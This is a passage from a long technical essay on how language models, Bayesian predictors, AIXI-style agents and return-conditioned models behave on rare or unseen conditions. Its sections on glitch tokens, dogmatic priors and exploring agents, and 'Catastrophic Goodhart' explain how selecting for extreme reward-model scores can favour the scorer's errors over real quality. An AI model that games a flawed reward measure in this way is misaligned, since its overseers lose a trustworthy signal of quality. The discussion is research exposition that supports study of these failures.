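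The limit is a worst case, though. If a model's errors were spread evenly over all documents, the divergence given E would be about 0.1 nats, a millionth of the limit. So we can't tell from the average loss whether the model's predictions given E are excellent or terrible.

Improving the model's predictions given E would also barely reduce the average training loss. A billion documents would include about a thousand in which this E holds. If the model's loss on each of these were 10,000 nats too high, eliminating that excess would lower the average loss by only 0.01 nats per document. For an event of probability 10^−10, the chance that a billion documents include no example is (1 − 10^−10)^(10^9), or about e^(−0.1), which is 90%.

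### How neural networks smooth

An n-gram model keeps a separate count for each context, so it can't learn about one context from another except through a rule like back-off. As contexts get longer, there are soon too many for the training text to cover. *N-gram Language Models* gives the example of Shakespeare, who used 29,066 different words in 884,647 words of text. That vocabulary allows about 844 million pairs and 7 × 10^17 sequences of four words.

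A neural network instead uses the same parameters for every context. It turns each token in the prompt into a list of numbers, called a *vector*, and combines these vectors into one for the whole context. It scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the numbers in the context vector, using a different set of weights for each token. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, and similar contexts end up with similar predictions. Training the network to predict what follows "ruby" also changes its predictions after "sapphire", and after strings that occur nowhere in the data.

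Suppose the vector of an unseen context lies exactly halfway between those of two well-sampled contexts. The probabilities of three words are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 after the first context, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 after the second. Because the scores are weighted sums, each word's score in the unseen context is the average of its scores in the other two. Averaging scores before the softmax is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling. The geometric means are 0.4, 0.265 and 0.1, so the predicted probabilities are 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13. This smoothing rule is as definite as Kneser–Ney, but nobody chose which two contexts would be the neighbours.

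An experiment in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* by Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues gives some idea of which contexts a network treats as similar. They wrote the numbers from zero to two million in English words and used various formulas to make some numbers more common than others. They trained a small network of 6.3 million parameters on a sample a tenth the size of the list, then compared its probabilities with the true ones.

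The network did well when the pattern depended directly on the words. In one version, a number's probability rose and fell in a wave that repeated every ten numbers, so its last word was enough to determine its position in the wave. The measured divergence from the true distribution fell from 0.43 to 0.007 during training, although most of the numbers never appeared in the training data. In another version, the wave repeated every three numbers, and numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 were about 14 times as common as those that leave a remainder of 2. The network gave them all roughly equal probabilities, and the divergence rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.73.

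Ranga and colleagues also found that their networks gave too much probability to "one", the other numbers up to ten, and the multiples of ten. These strings occur inside many longer ones, such as "one hundred and six". The error resembles back-off to overall frequency, where a string that is common because it appears within longer strings also gets a high probability by itself. Kneser and Ney designed their rule to prevent this for pairs of words, but an ordinary network has no built-in correction for it.

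### When known parts can be combined

The best argument against worrying about unseen contexts is that a model can combine parts it has seen separately. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) gives the example of a report that a pond in a Montreal park was full of Diet Coke. Probably nobody had written that before, but most people would say it is far more probable as English than a string of half-words, because they know about ponds, parks, soft drinks and English sentences. On this view, p(E) is the wrong measure, because the model learns from everything that shares a part with E.

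Suppose that at a port the odds that a ship is late are 1 to 9 on an ordinary day, 1 to 1 during a strike and 1 to 3 in a storm. A strike therefore multiplies the odds by 9, and a storm multiplies them by 3. Nobody has recorded a strike during a storm, but if the two factors act independently on the odds, we can predict that case from the other three. The odds would be 1/9 × 9 × 3, or 3 to 1, so a ship would be late with probability 75%.

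Now suppose the dockers suspend their strikes in storms, for safety. The odds then return to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The three observed cases are the same in both versions, so a model can't tell from them which version is true. It could still get this right if its training text described how dockers behave in other emergencies, but then it would be relying on data about the combination or something very similar.

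So recombination works when there are plenty of data on each part and the parts interact as they do in the cases the model has seen. In the experiment with numbers, the wave of ten satisfied both conditions, because the last word had the same effect whatever came before it. The wave of three is close to the worst possible case for recombination. Whether a number is divisible by 3 depends on all its digits together, and knowing that it ends in "seven" tells you nothing about the remainder. Each part by itself carries no information about the answer. (A larger network with more training might learn the arithmetic, so the failure isn't evidence about what current models can do with numbers.)

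This also means recombination isn't equally reliable for every kind of unusual prompt. A recipe with an odd ingredient, or a letter from a fictional town, mostly uses familiar parts in their familiar roles. An unprecedented war or financial crisis is often unprecedented because several things happened together and affected one another. A model can write fluent news reports about such an event, since the parts of a news report combine as usual, and still be wrong about what would happen. Its fluency is therefore poor evidence that it has learned how the events interact.

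### How well neural models estimate rare text

The true probability of an English sentence is unknown, so you can't directly check a model's estimate of it. LeBrun and colleagues instead made an artificial language whose true probabilities they could compute. They trained a mid-sized GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained new networks on a million sentences of this output and compared the networks' probabilities with the true ones for 500,000 fresh sentences.

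The new networks gave the fresh sentences too little probability. Any imperfect model does this on average, because the average of log(p/q) over sentences drawn from p is the divergence, which is positive whenever q differs from p. But the underestimate also grew as sentences became rarer. After about five passes through the data, the error on the training sentences had almost disappeared, for rare and common sentences alike.

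More data helped, up to a point. With 30 million training sentences instead of a million, the errors shrank and then levelled off.

To find out where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in the test sentences, up to 30 times per sentence. The network gave the damaged sentences too much probability, so it had spread its probability too evenly over possible strings, at the expense of rare but well-formed ones. This affects conditioning because the odds between two explanations of a strange prompt depend on ratios of these small probabilities.

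The networks were small by current standards, and the artificial language came from a network of the same type, which should have made it easier to learn than English. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial language may differ from real language in ways that affected the results. It seems safe to conclude that a low average loss can hide systematic errors on rare text, but this experiment can't show how large those errors are in today's models.

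### Measuring very small output probabilities

A related problem is estimating how often a model would do something very rare. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe, wants such estimates because a widely used model may receive far more inputs than anyone can test. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton developed several methods for making them in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs* (2024). They fixed a distribution of random inputs, chose a token, and estimated how often the model would rank that token first.

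Each chosen token was the model's top-ranked output with a probability between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. In that many runs, plain sampling would produce even the most common of these tokens less than once on average.

*Importance sampling* solves this by drawing from a different distribution, in which the rare event is common, and correcting for the change. For example, the probability that 20 fair coin tosses all land heads is 2^−20, or about one in a million. If you instead toss a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, all 20 tosses land heads in about 36% of trials. Each of those trials counts as (0.5/0.95)^20, or about 0.00000266, and every other trial counts as zero. The average is close to the correct answer, 0.00000095, after a few hundred trials instead of many millions.

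For a language model, the difficulty is finding inputs that make the rare token likely. One method scores each input token by its average effect on the target token's score. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs on which the target scores highly, so it can capture effects that depend on several tokens together. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

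Importance sampling fails if you can't find any input that produces the event. *Activation extrapolation* doesn't need such an input. In its more successful version, you record the network's internal vector on many random inputs, split each vector into two uncorrelated parts, and pair every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 vectors into about 4 billion artificial vectors, and you count how many would produce the token. Like the earlier recombination method, this gives the right result only if the two parts are independent. ARC reports that this version beat plain sampling but did worse than both importance sampling methods.

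The tests used models with one, two or four layers, inputs in which every token was independent of the others, and outputs of a single token. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, work with whole completions. They start from an ordinary completion, repeatedly propose a variation, and accept or reject it according to how far it moves towards the property they want. In their demonstration, the prompt is "The sky is" and the property is complicated wording. They claim a 10^8-fold improvement over direct sampling.

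All these methods measure the learned distribution. They can show that a model would produce a certain output once in a hundred million tries, but not whether that probability is well founded, because the network's predictions for such inputs may come almost entirely from its inductive bias.

### Tokens with almost no training

Even the strangest prompts so far consist of tokens that occur often in the training data, but a few tokens hardly occur there at all. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, by merging frequent sequences of characters in one collection of text, and then train the network, often on a different or more heavily filtered collection. A string that is common in the first collection and missing from the second gets its own token, but that token gets almost no training. Merging also creates undertrained tokens because it builds long tokens in stages and leaves the intermediate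 pieces in the vocabulary. If a piece is always followed by the rest of the longer token, the tokenizer never uses the piece by itself.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made these *glitch tokens* widely known in 2023 with their post *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They had grouped the tokens of openly available models by their vectors and noticed odd strings whose vectors lay near the centre of the whole set. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space, the name of a Reddit user who was active in a forum where people count upwards together. Rumbelow and Watkins then asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which used the same vocabulary, to repeat the strings. For " SolidGoldMagikarp" they got "distribute". Other strings produced insults, evasions or unrelated words. Some prompts got different replies on different runs, even at a setting that should always select the most probable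 token. The final list had more than a hundred strings.

The training procedure explains part of this. At every position in the training text, it raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all the others. A token that never comes next only has its score lowered, so the network becomes very unlikely to output it, even when asked to repeat it. If the network keeps separate vectors for reading and producing tokens, the reading vector of a token missing from the training text changes only through general effects, such as the steady shrinking of all parameters, and stays close to its random starting values or to zero. The rest of the network then processes a vector that has no learned meaning.

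None of the three counting rules behaves like this. Add-one smoothing gives an answer that looks like ignorance, but a glitch token can produce a specific and confident answer, such as "distribute", that results by accident from the starting values and from training on other tokens.

Sander Land and Max Bartolo searched for such tokens systematically in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). Training lowers the scores of all unused tokens in much the same way, so they end up with similar output weights. Land and Bartolo used this similarity to list candidates, then tested whether each model could repeat them. They found under-trained tokens in every model family they examined, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, which would be 100 to 1,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000.

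The problem has persisted beyond its first examples. In May 2024, Zeyi Yang reported in *MIT Technology Review* that many of the longest Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o were phrases from spam and pornography websites.

Developers can prevent glitch tokens by building the tokenizer from the text they will train on, or by removing tokens that the training text never uses. OpenAI's later models have a different vocabulary, which has under-trained tokens of its own but splits "SolidGoldMagikarp" into common pieces such as "Solid" and "Gold", so these models can repeat the name as they would any unusual name. Copying is the most reliable form of recombination because it works the same way for any string, but it gives the model no information about the Reddit user.

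## An ideal Bayesian predictor and the actions it never takes

Counting models have no counts for sequences they have never seen, and neural networks' predictions for those sequences depend on biases that nobody chose. These problems may arise because the predictors are too limited. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that has unlimited computing power and starts with every hypothesis a computer program can express. If its answers to strange prompts are also uninformed, a better approximation to it won't solve the problem.

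### Solomonoff's mixture

A hypothesis here is a probability distribution over sequences, written ν, that some program can compute. Its complexity K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν to a fixed general-purpose computer, the *reference machine*. Solomonoff's mixture M gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 2^−K(ν) and adds up the weighted predictions:

M(x) = sum over all ν of 2^−K(ν) × ν(x)

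A hypothesis with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight. As data arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave the data the highest probability.

No program can compute M exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of everything. M is still relevant to language models. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) builds on the observation that if each training sequence comes from a process drawn at random from some prior, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayesian mixture under that prior.

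Suppose the data come from a process μ that a program can compute. The sum for M(x) includes the term 2^−K(μ) × μ(x), and no term is negative, so M(x) is at least that large. Taking logarithms shows that M's total log loss exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) bits, however long the data run. If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe and the data contain a million symbols, the excess averages at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol.

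K depends on the reference machine, but this matters little for prediction in the long run. Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that switching to another machine changes the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence by at most a constant.

### What an improbable condition costs

This guarantee covers a sequence from its first symbol, but someone who prompts M wants to know how good the predictions are after the prompt. Let E be the prompt and y the continuation.

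1. Applied to the whole text, the guarantee is log2(μ(Ey)/M(Ey)) ≤ K(μ).
2. The ratio formula splits μ(Ey) into μ(E) × μ(y|E), and it splits M(Ey) in the same way.
3. Moving the terms for E to the right-hand side gives

log2(μ(y|E)/M(y|E)) ≤ K(μ) + log2(M(E)/μ(E))

The left-hand side is M's extra log loss on the continuation, compared with a predictor that knows μ. If μ(E) = 2^−60 and M(E) = 2^−20, the last term is 40 bits. With K(μ) = 100, the limit rises from 100 bits to 140.

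The 40 bits appear because E counts as evidence against the true process. After E, the weight of μ is 2^−K(μ) × μ(E)/M(E), and the right-hand side of the inequality is minus the logarithm of that weight. Training on a lot of data from μ may not prevent this. Suppose training has left only about a thousandth of the weight (2^−10) with rivals to μ, and these rivals give E a probability of 2^−10. M(E) is then about 2^−20, as before. After E, the weight of μ falls from 99.9% to about one in a trillion, and M continues the text as the rivals would. This is why the report about the broken Moon turned into a short story.

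If μ itself produces the data, this almost never happens. According to *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the ratio M(x)/μ(x) averages at most 1 over data drawn from μ. Since the ratio is never negative, it can reach 2^40 with probability at most 2^−40. So an observer who finds such an E in naturally occurring data is right to doubt μ. The bound doesn't apply when a user types E, because μ didn't produce the prompt.

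The 40 bits are also an upper limit, sometimes a loose one. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) proves that the extra loss after E is at most K(μ|E) + K(length of E) bits plus a constant, however improbable E is. Here K(μ|E) is the length of the shortest description of μ for a machine that already has E. The proof works because the mixture includes hypotheses on which the data follow M up to some position and a simpler process after it. Stating that position takes about 20 bits for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, again up to a constant. If μ gave the prompt a probability of 2^−10,000, this limit could be thousands of bits lower than the first.

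Both limits apply to a predictor that sees the true continuation as it goes along and learns from its mistakes. A language model completing a prompt conditions on its own output instead, so an early mistake becomes part of the evidence for the next prediction.

M can also fail for longer if someone keeps interfering. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider a sequence of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it. If an adversary picks the other bits, M's probability for the correct copy need not approach 1. M leaves some probability for the sequence stopping. If you rescale its predictions to remove this, M learns the copying rule and any other deterministic rule of this kind. Whether rescaling also works for rules that involve chance is an open problem.

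Any predictor people could build would only approximate M. As with the neural networks, a small average excess loss still allows terrible predictions after a rare opening, and an opening that is rare under the mixture can be certain under a particular process. Li and Teng show that infinitely many computable processes μ are exposed to such errors, with a penalty proportional to 2^K(μ). The penalty stays small when averaged over processes weighted by their priors.

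### The dogmatic prior

So far, the data has come from outside the predictor, but an agent's data depends partly on the actions it chooses. Marcus Hutter's *AIXI*, a theoretical agent from 2000, uses a universal mixture over environments and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. Its predictions about the results of the actions it takes become accurate, but its predictions about the results of other actions may not.

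*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives a minimal example. A safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 50%. An untried action does so with probability 90%, but the agent's model puts this at 10%. If the training data contain only the safe action, the model's excess log loss is exactly zero. An agent that plans with this model always takes the safe action, and its average reward per round is 0.4 lower than if it took the untried one.

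That model is wrong about the untried action. Leike and Hutter show that an agent can get stuck in the same way even if it gives positive probability to every computable environment. Their theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, finite sets of actions and observations, and discounting that makes a policy's value a weighted average of its future rewards. For any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε greater than 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which the action π prescribes is the only optimal one whenever the history is consistent with π and π's expected value under ξ from that point on is greater than ε.

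The proof constructs ξ′ from an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and pays 0 forever after the first departure. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

With ε = 0.01, ν has about 99% of the weight. If the agent departs from π, it gets no reward under ν and at most 1 under the remaining 1% of the weight. Departing is therefore worth at most 0.0099, while following π is worth more than 0.01, so the agent follows π.

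While it follows π, the agent also never corrects its belief in ν, because ν and ξ give every observation the same probability. The odds between them don't move, so after a million steps ν still has 99% of the weight. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior *dogmatic*. The agent leaves π only if it expects very little future reward from following it, because it then has little to lose.

The mixture ξ′ still gives positive probability to environments in which leaving π brings a reward of 1 forever. So the question of what happens if the agent leaves π has a well-defined answer, but nothing the agent has observed bears on it. The sellers in the market with guarantees were in a similar position, since what buyers would have believed about a missing guarantee kept any seller from leaving one out and seeing what happened.

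Leike and Hutter give an example in which a dogmatic prior makes an agent do worse than random guessing. The task pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and the prior makes the agent stick to a policy that gets every third bit right. The agent earns 1/3 per bit on average, whereas random guessing earns 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward, however, does well at this task, because a threat about the distant future has no effect on it.

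The agent explores exactly as much as its prior recommends, so one could argue that it makes no mistake. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of a formal measure of intelligence, which averages reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. But those weights, like the agent's prior, depend on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the weights come from a different machine. Their proof uses specially constructed priors, so it doesn't show that a prior someone would naturally pick is dogmatic.

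### Choosing a better reference machine

That suggests ruling out the constructed priors. You could accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short extra program, and that the standard machine can imitate with an equally short one. Leike and Hutter calculated that, with ε = 0.01, their dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the standard one. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the standard machine needs roughly as many bits as it takes to describe the standard machine, π and ε. A strict limit would therefore exclude dogmas about complicated policies, but a dogma about a simple policy, such as "always do nothing", could pass. The rule also doesn't settle which machine should be the standard.

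In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid that choice by letting computers emulate one another at random, so that those hard to emulate would get little weight. He proved that this fails for the set of all computers, because the process has no stable distribution over them. Restricting the set helps in some situations.

Another option is to restrict the hypotheses to environments in which the agent can always get back to any earlier state. The Bayesian agent then converges to the best possible behaviour, provided it looks further and further ahead. No action in these environments leads to permanent punishment, so a dogmatic prior cannot deter the agent from an action by predicting such punishment. The drawback is that the agent rules out every irreversible event in advance.

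### Forcing the agent to explore

The more direct remedy is to make the agent try actions that look bad under its prior. In *Thompson sampling*, as *AIXIjs* (2017) describes it, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in a hundred is a hypothesis other than ν. If the agent then leaves π and receives any reward, which is impossible under ν, the weight of ν drops to zero. Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal in mean*, meaning that the expected gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best it could achieve from its current position shrinks to zero, whichever universal prior it started with.

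The phrase "from its current position" matters because an agent in an inescapable trap may be doing as well as anyone can there. Leike and Hutter make this complaint about a related guarantee for an agent called BayesExp, which explores even when it has good reason to expect this to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, unless the environment offers them near-perfect rewards forever, agents with such guarantees must try everything infinitely often. Eventually every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes impossible to bring about.

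*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that leaves exploration to trusted mentors. At step t, the agent hands control to a mentor with probability t^(−1/3), which is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step 1,000,000. The share of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best mentor shrinks towards zero. The agent also assigns some probability to a large loss that never occurs in the real environment. This makes it cautious about anything new, and it calls a mentor whenever its expected reward falls too low. The method resembles a dogmatic prior used to make the agent safer, with the mentors supplying the evidence. It gives the agent no evidence about actions that no mentor would take, and the agent is only as safe as its mentors.

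All these remedies produce the missing data by making the condition come true. Staging rare events in a predictor's training data serves the same purpose. But nobody can stage the Moon breaking in two, so a predictor's answer to that prompt depends on what it has learned from related data and, beyond that, on its prior. Even for M, the odds that the prompt came from a real catastrophe, a novel or something odder (perhaps a program that contains a reasoner with aims of its own) would then depend on the lengths of their programs, which vary with the choice of machine.

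## Asking a model for a better result than any in its data

An agent can learn about untried actions by exploring or by watching a mentor, but sometimes it has only a fixed record of what other players did. *Offline reinforcement learning* tries to learn good behaviour from such a record. One popular method treats this as a prediction problem by training a model to continue the record, then prompting it with the claim that the outcome was excellent. Because the claimed outcome is a number, we can calculate exactly how rare it is in the data and compare it with what the model achieved.

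### Rewards as prompts

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained the kind of network used in GPT language models on recorded *episodes*. In an episode, a player repeatedly sees a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The method works like this:

1. For every step of a finished episode, add up the rewards from that step to the end. This sum is the *return-to-go*. If the rewards were 0, 2 and 1, the returns-to-go are 3, 3 and 1.
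2. Write the episode as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions, and train the network to predict each action from what precedes it.
3. To use the model, enter the return you want as the first return-to-go, along with the current state. The network outputs an action.
4. Carry out the action, subtract the reward from your request, and repeat.

In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a network of points, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. Although none of the walks was directed towards the goal, the model produced the shortest paths to it when made to favour high returns.

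With unlimited data, Bayes' rule gives the model's answer. Let β(a|s) be the share of recorded players who took action a in state s. When the user requests a return of g, the model takes action a with probability

π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) × P(g|s,a) / P(g|s)

So the model reweights the recorded behaviour toward actions that more often led to g. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula for continuous returns, with densities in place of probabilities.

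### Conditioning on luck

Suppose a game has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1, while the gamble gives 10 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. The record contains 500 episodes of each action. On average, 500 episodes have a reward of 1, five have a reward of 10 and 495 have a reward of 0.

If you ask for 1, the model plays safe and earns 1. If you ask for 10, it always gambles, because every recorded episode that paid 10 was a gamble, and it earns 0.1 on average. Its prediction is correct, since a player who won 10 must have gambled, but using that prediction as advice is a mistake. More recorded episodes would only make the model more confident.

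If you ask for 20, the formula gives 0/0, but a network still computes an answer from the number. Consider two formulas for the log-odds of gambling, where c is a large positive constant:

- c(g − 0.5)(g − 5)
- c(g − 0.5)(g − 5)(15 − g)

Both are positive at 0 and 10 and negative at 1, so both reproduce the record almost perfectly. At 20, the first leads to gambling and the second to playing safe. The training loss is nearly the same for both, so the network's answer at 20 depends on its inductive bias.

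Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) proved in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a model trained on unlimited data can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if conditioning on that outcome leaves the environment's own probabilities unchanged. Requesting a 10 violates this condition because the gamble wins 1% of the time overall but 100% of the time in episodes that paid 10.

Their remedy, ESPER, changes the labels. One network sorts episodes into clusters, and its training penalises any clustering that helps predict what the environment does next, so the clusters should reflect what the player did and not how lucky the player was. ESPER labels each episode with the average return of its cluster and trains the model on those labels. In the two-action game, ideal clusters would separate safe episodes (label 1) from gambles (label 0.1). Asking for 1 would then produce the safe action, and 10, like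 20, would match no label in the data.

Paster and colleagues tested this on a game with three actions, using 100,000 steps of random play. One action always paid 1. A second paid 1 half the time but averaged −2.5. When asked for 1, an ideal return-conditioned model takes the second action a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average. The Decision Transformer's best average for any requested return was −0.02, while ESPER and a conventional method both scored 1.0. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the Decision Transformer won 57% of games and ESPER won 81%. Training on all five million frames instead of 5% of them did not help the Decision Transformer.

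Most standard tests are deterministic or nearly so, which Paster and colleagues think has hidden the problem. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the clusters it finds.

### What a guarantee costs when the return is rare

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bounded the shortfall between the requested return and the average return achieved. They assume unlimited data and rewards between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, and make three further assumptions:

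- From every starting state, the recorded behaviour achieves the requested return with probability at least α.
- At each step, the environment departs from its usual response to an action with probability at most ε.
- The request falls by exactly the reward received, as in step 4 of the method above.

The shortfall is then at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a ten-step game with ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 if one episode in ten achieves the requested return. If one in a hundred does, the limit is 10.2, which is useless because the maximum return is 10. Like the ε/p(E) limit for predictors, this one grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the condition.

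A game with one action shows that the bound can't be much tighter. If the action gives a reward of 1 with probability ε and you ask for 1, then α equals ε. The model gets ε on average, so the shortfall is nearly 1, and the bound is just over 1.

In a fully deterministic game, ε is zero, and with unlimited data the shortfall is too, however rare the requested return. With a finite record, the error again grows with 1/α. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show how large this error can get with a deterministic game, described here with rooms and buttons. A player chooses between two rooms and then has 20 chances to press a button. The right button gives a reward of 1 in room A and 0.5 in room B, and the wrong button ends all further rewards. Recorded players choose the rooms equally often, but they press the right button 10% of the time in A and 50% in B.

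Room A is better for someone who knows the buttons. But if you ask the model for a total of 5, it goes to room B. Earning 5 takes five right presses in A or ten in B, then a wrong one. Ten right presses at 50% are much likelier than five at 10%, so the odds are more than 50 to 1 that a recorded player who earned 5 was in B. The model goes to A only if you ask for more than 10, a total that is impossible in B. Fewer than one recorded episode in 10 billion earns that much. A conventional method that estimates the value of each press separately would need only enough episodes for every button to have been pressed in both rooms.

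Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded 100 random walks of 400 steps on a plane with a goal region in the middle, then scored the walks in several ways. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, the return-conditioned models did well, though not as well as the best conventional method. When only the goal gave a reward, they did poorly. When each step in a ring around the goal also gave a reward of −1, they never reached a positive return. The ring is larger than the goal, so almost any walk that reached the goal had collected more penalty than reward, and the models were being asked for a return that was rare or absent in the data.

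They also used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for simulated robots and similar tasks, and conventional methods did better on most of the datasets they tried. Return conditioning did well on a set of only 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen, where the data were good but covered few situations. With 5,000 expert episodes of the same task, the conventional methods caught up.

### Requests beyond the record

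The rooms can mislead a model about returns that occur in the data. For returns that don't occur in the data, experimental results vary.

Chen and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range. In the Atari game Pong and in two simulated running tasks, the achieved return matched the request almost exactly. In Seaquest, another Atari game, the model could exceed the best episode in its data when asked to. That is extrapolation, but a poor record is easier to beat than a good one, and the model's average score was only 2.5 on a scale where random play gets 0 and a professional player gets 100.

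*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on nine D4RL tasks with DWM, a model that predicts several future steps at once. Here too, requesting a higher return than any in the data usually gave the best performance, and it generally made the model's predictions more accurate. In such tasks, a higher return may mostly mean doing the same thing better, so the request moves the model towards the best of what it has seen. The two-action game offers no way to do the same thing better.

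Brandfonbrener and colleagues examined where a gain of this kind comes from. Some of their recordings led from the starting area up to a middle region, and others led from the left side to the goal. No recording went all the way from start to goal, but a model could get there by joining the two halves, which researchers call *stitching*. A simple return-conditioned network, asked for a return that no recording from the start had achieved, did this almost as well as conventional methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it conditions on the whole history, and every recorded history that began at the start continued to the top of the area.

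They then added recordings of movement from the start in another direction, and the simple network failed too. It had succeeded earlier only because it responded to a return it had never seen by copying the most common recorded behaviour, which happened to lead the right way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the central limitation of these models.

Choosing a good action that nobody recorded is harder still. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) compared several methods at a single state. The Decision Transformer had limited ability to go beyond the recorded actions, while methods that followed a separate estimate of each action's value could select unrecorded ones. However, that estimate can be wrong where there are no data.

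The practical advice is therefore to ask for a high return that the data makes plausible. In the Decision Transformer, a person sets the target. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) describes a later version, which plays many games and uses the model's own prediction of the return to help set the target. This keeps the request close to the data, but a plausible return can still be a lucky one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that training doesn't constrain the response to a request far above the data, and that in an environment with chance events, a high request favours actions that occasionally give very high returns over those with a high average return.

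### When the score contains errors

An episode's return is what the player's choices would earn on average, plus luck. Similarly, a quality score is the true quality plus measurement error. Developers who train models on human ratings usually first train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate a text. Keeping only the outputs with extreme scores may select for the reward model's mistakes rather than for quality.

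Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, answer this for a score U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The answer depends on how quickly the probability of extreme values falls in the *tails* of the distributions of V and X.

The theorem about harmful errors has three conditions. The value V has a finite average. The error X is *subexponential*, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge. And the tail of V is lighter than that of X by enough that, for some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. Then, as t goes to infinity, the average of V given that the score U is at least t returns to its unconditional average, so selecting for extreme scores gives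 no better value on average than not selecting at all.

The opposite result holds if the tail of the error falls so fast that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for a normal distribution. The average of V given U ≥ t then grows without limit, provided V has a finite average and no upper bound.

In this example, V is normal with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The error either has the same distribution or is heavy-tailed, exceeding x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. For each error, the table shows the average true value of the outputs that pass each threshold.

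| Score at least | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With normal errors, value and error share the score equally. With heavy-tailed errors, some selection helps, but the benefit disappears as selection gets stronger. The 2023 post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, which became part of the paper, explains the difference by how quickly larger draws become rarer. Fewer than 1% of normal draws above 4 are also above 5, so a high total is most likely to come from a moderate amount of both. For the heavy-tailed error, 75% of draws above 10 are also above 11. Once the error is large, an even larger one is only slightly less likely, so a high total doesn't require an unusual value.

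A surprisingly easy success is a reason to worry, because it suggests that the errors are heavy-tailed. In the table, about one output in 940 scores 10 or more with heavy-tailed errors, compared with about one in 1.3 trillion with normal errors.

If the true value has the heavier tail, the same theorem applies with value and error swapped, and choosing extreme scores selects for high value. A fund might be in this position if its scores for start-ups have modest errors, because a few companies are worth thousands of times more than the rest. If the two tails are equally heavy, an extreme score comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, with equal probability.

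### Errors that depend on the value

The assumption that the error is independent of the value matters a lot here. Kwa and colleagues give an example with V as above and an error that averages zero for every value of V. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise, so the score is perfect for very good outputs. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, outputs with a score of about 100 would have an average value of about 20. In the example, their average value is below 1, because an output whose true value is 100 is far rarer than a mediocre output with an enormous error. Making the score more accurate for the best outputs has therefore made it useless for finding them. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average value as 0. It is actually 1, because the mediocre outputs closest to 1 require the smallest errors to reach a given high score,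 but this doesn't change their conclusion.)

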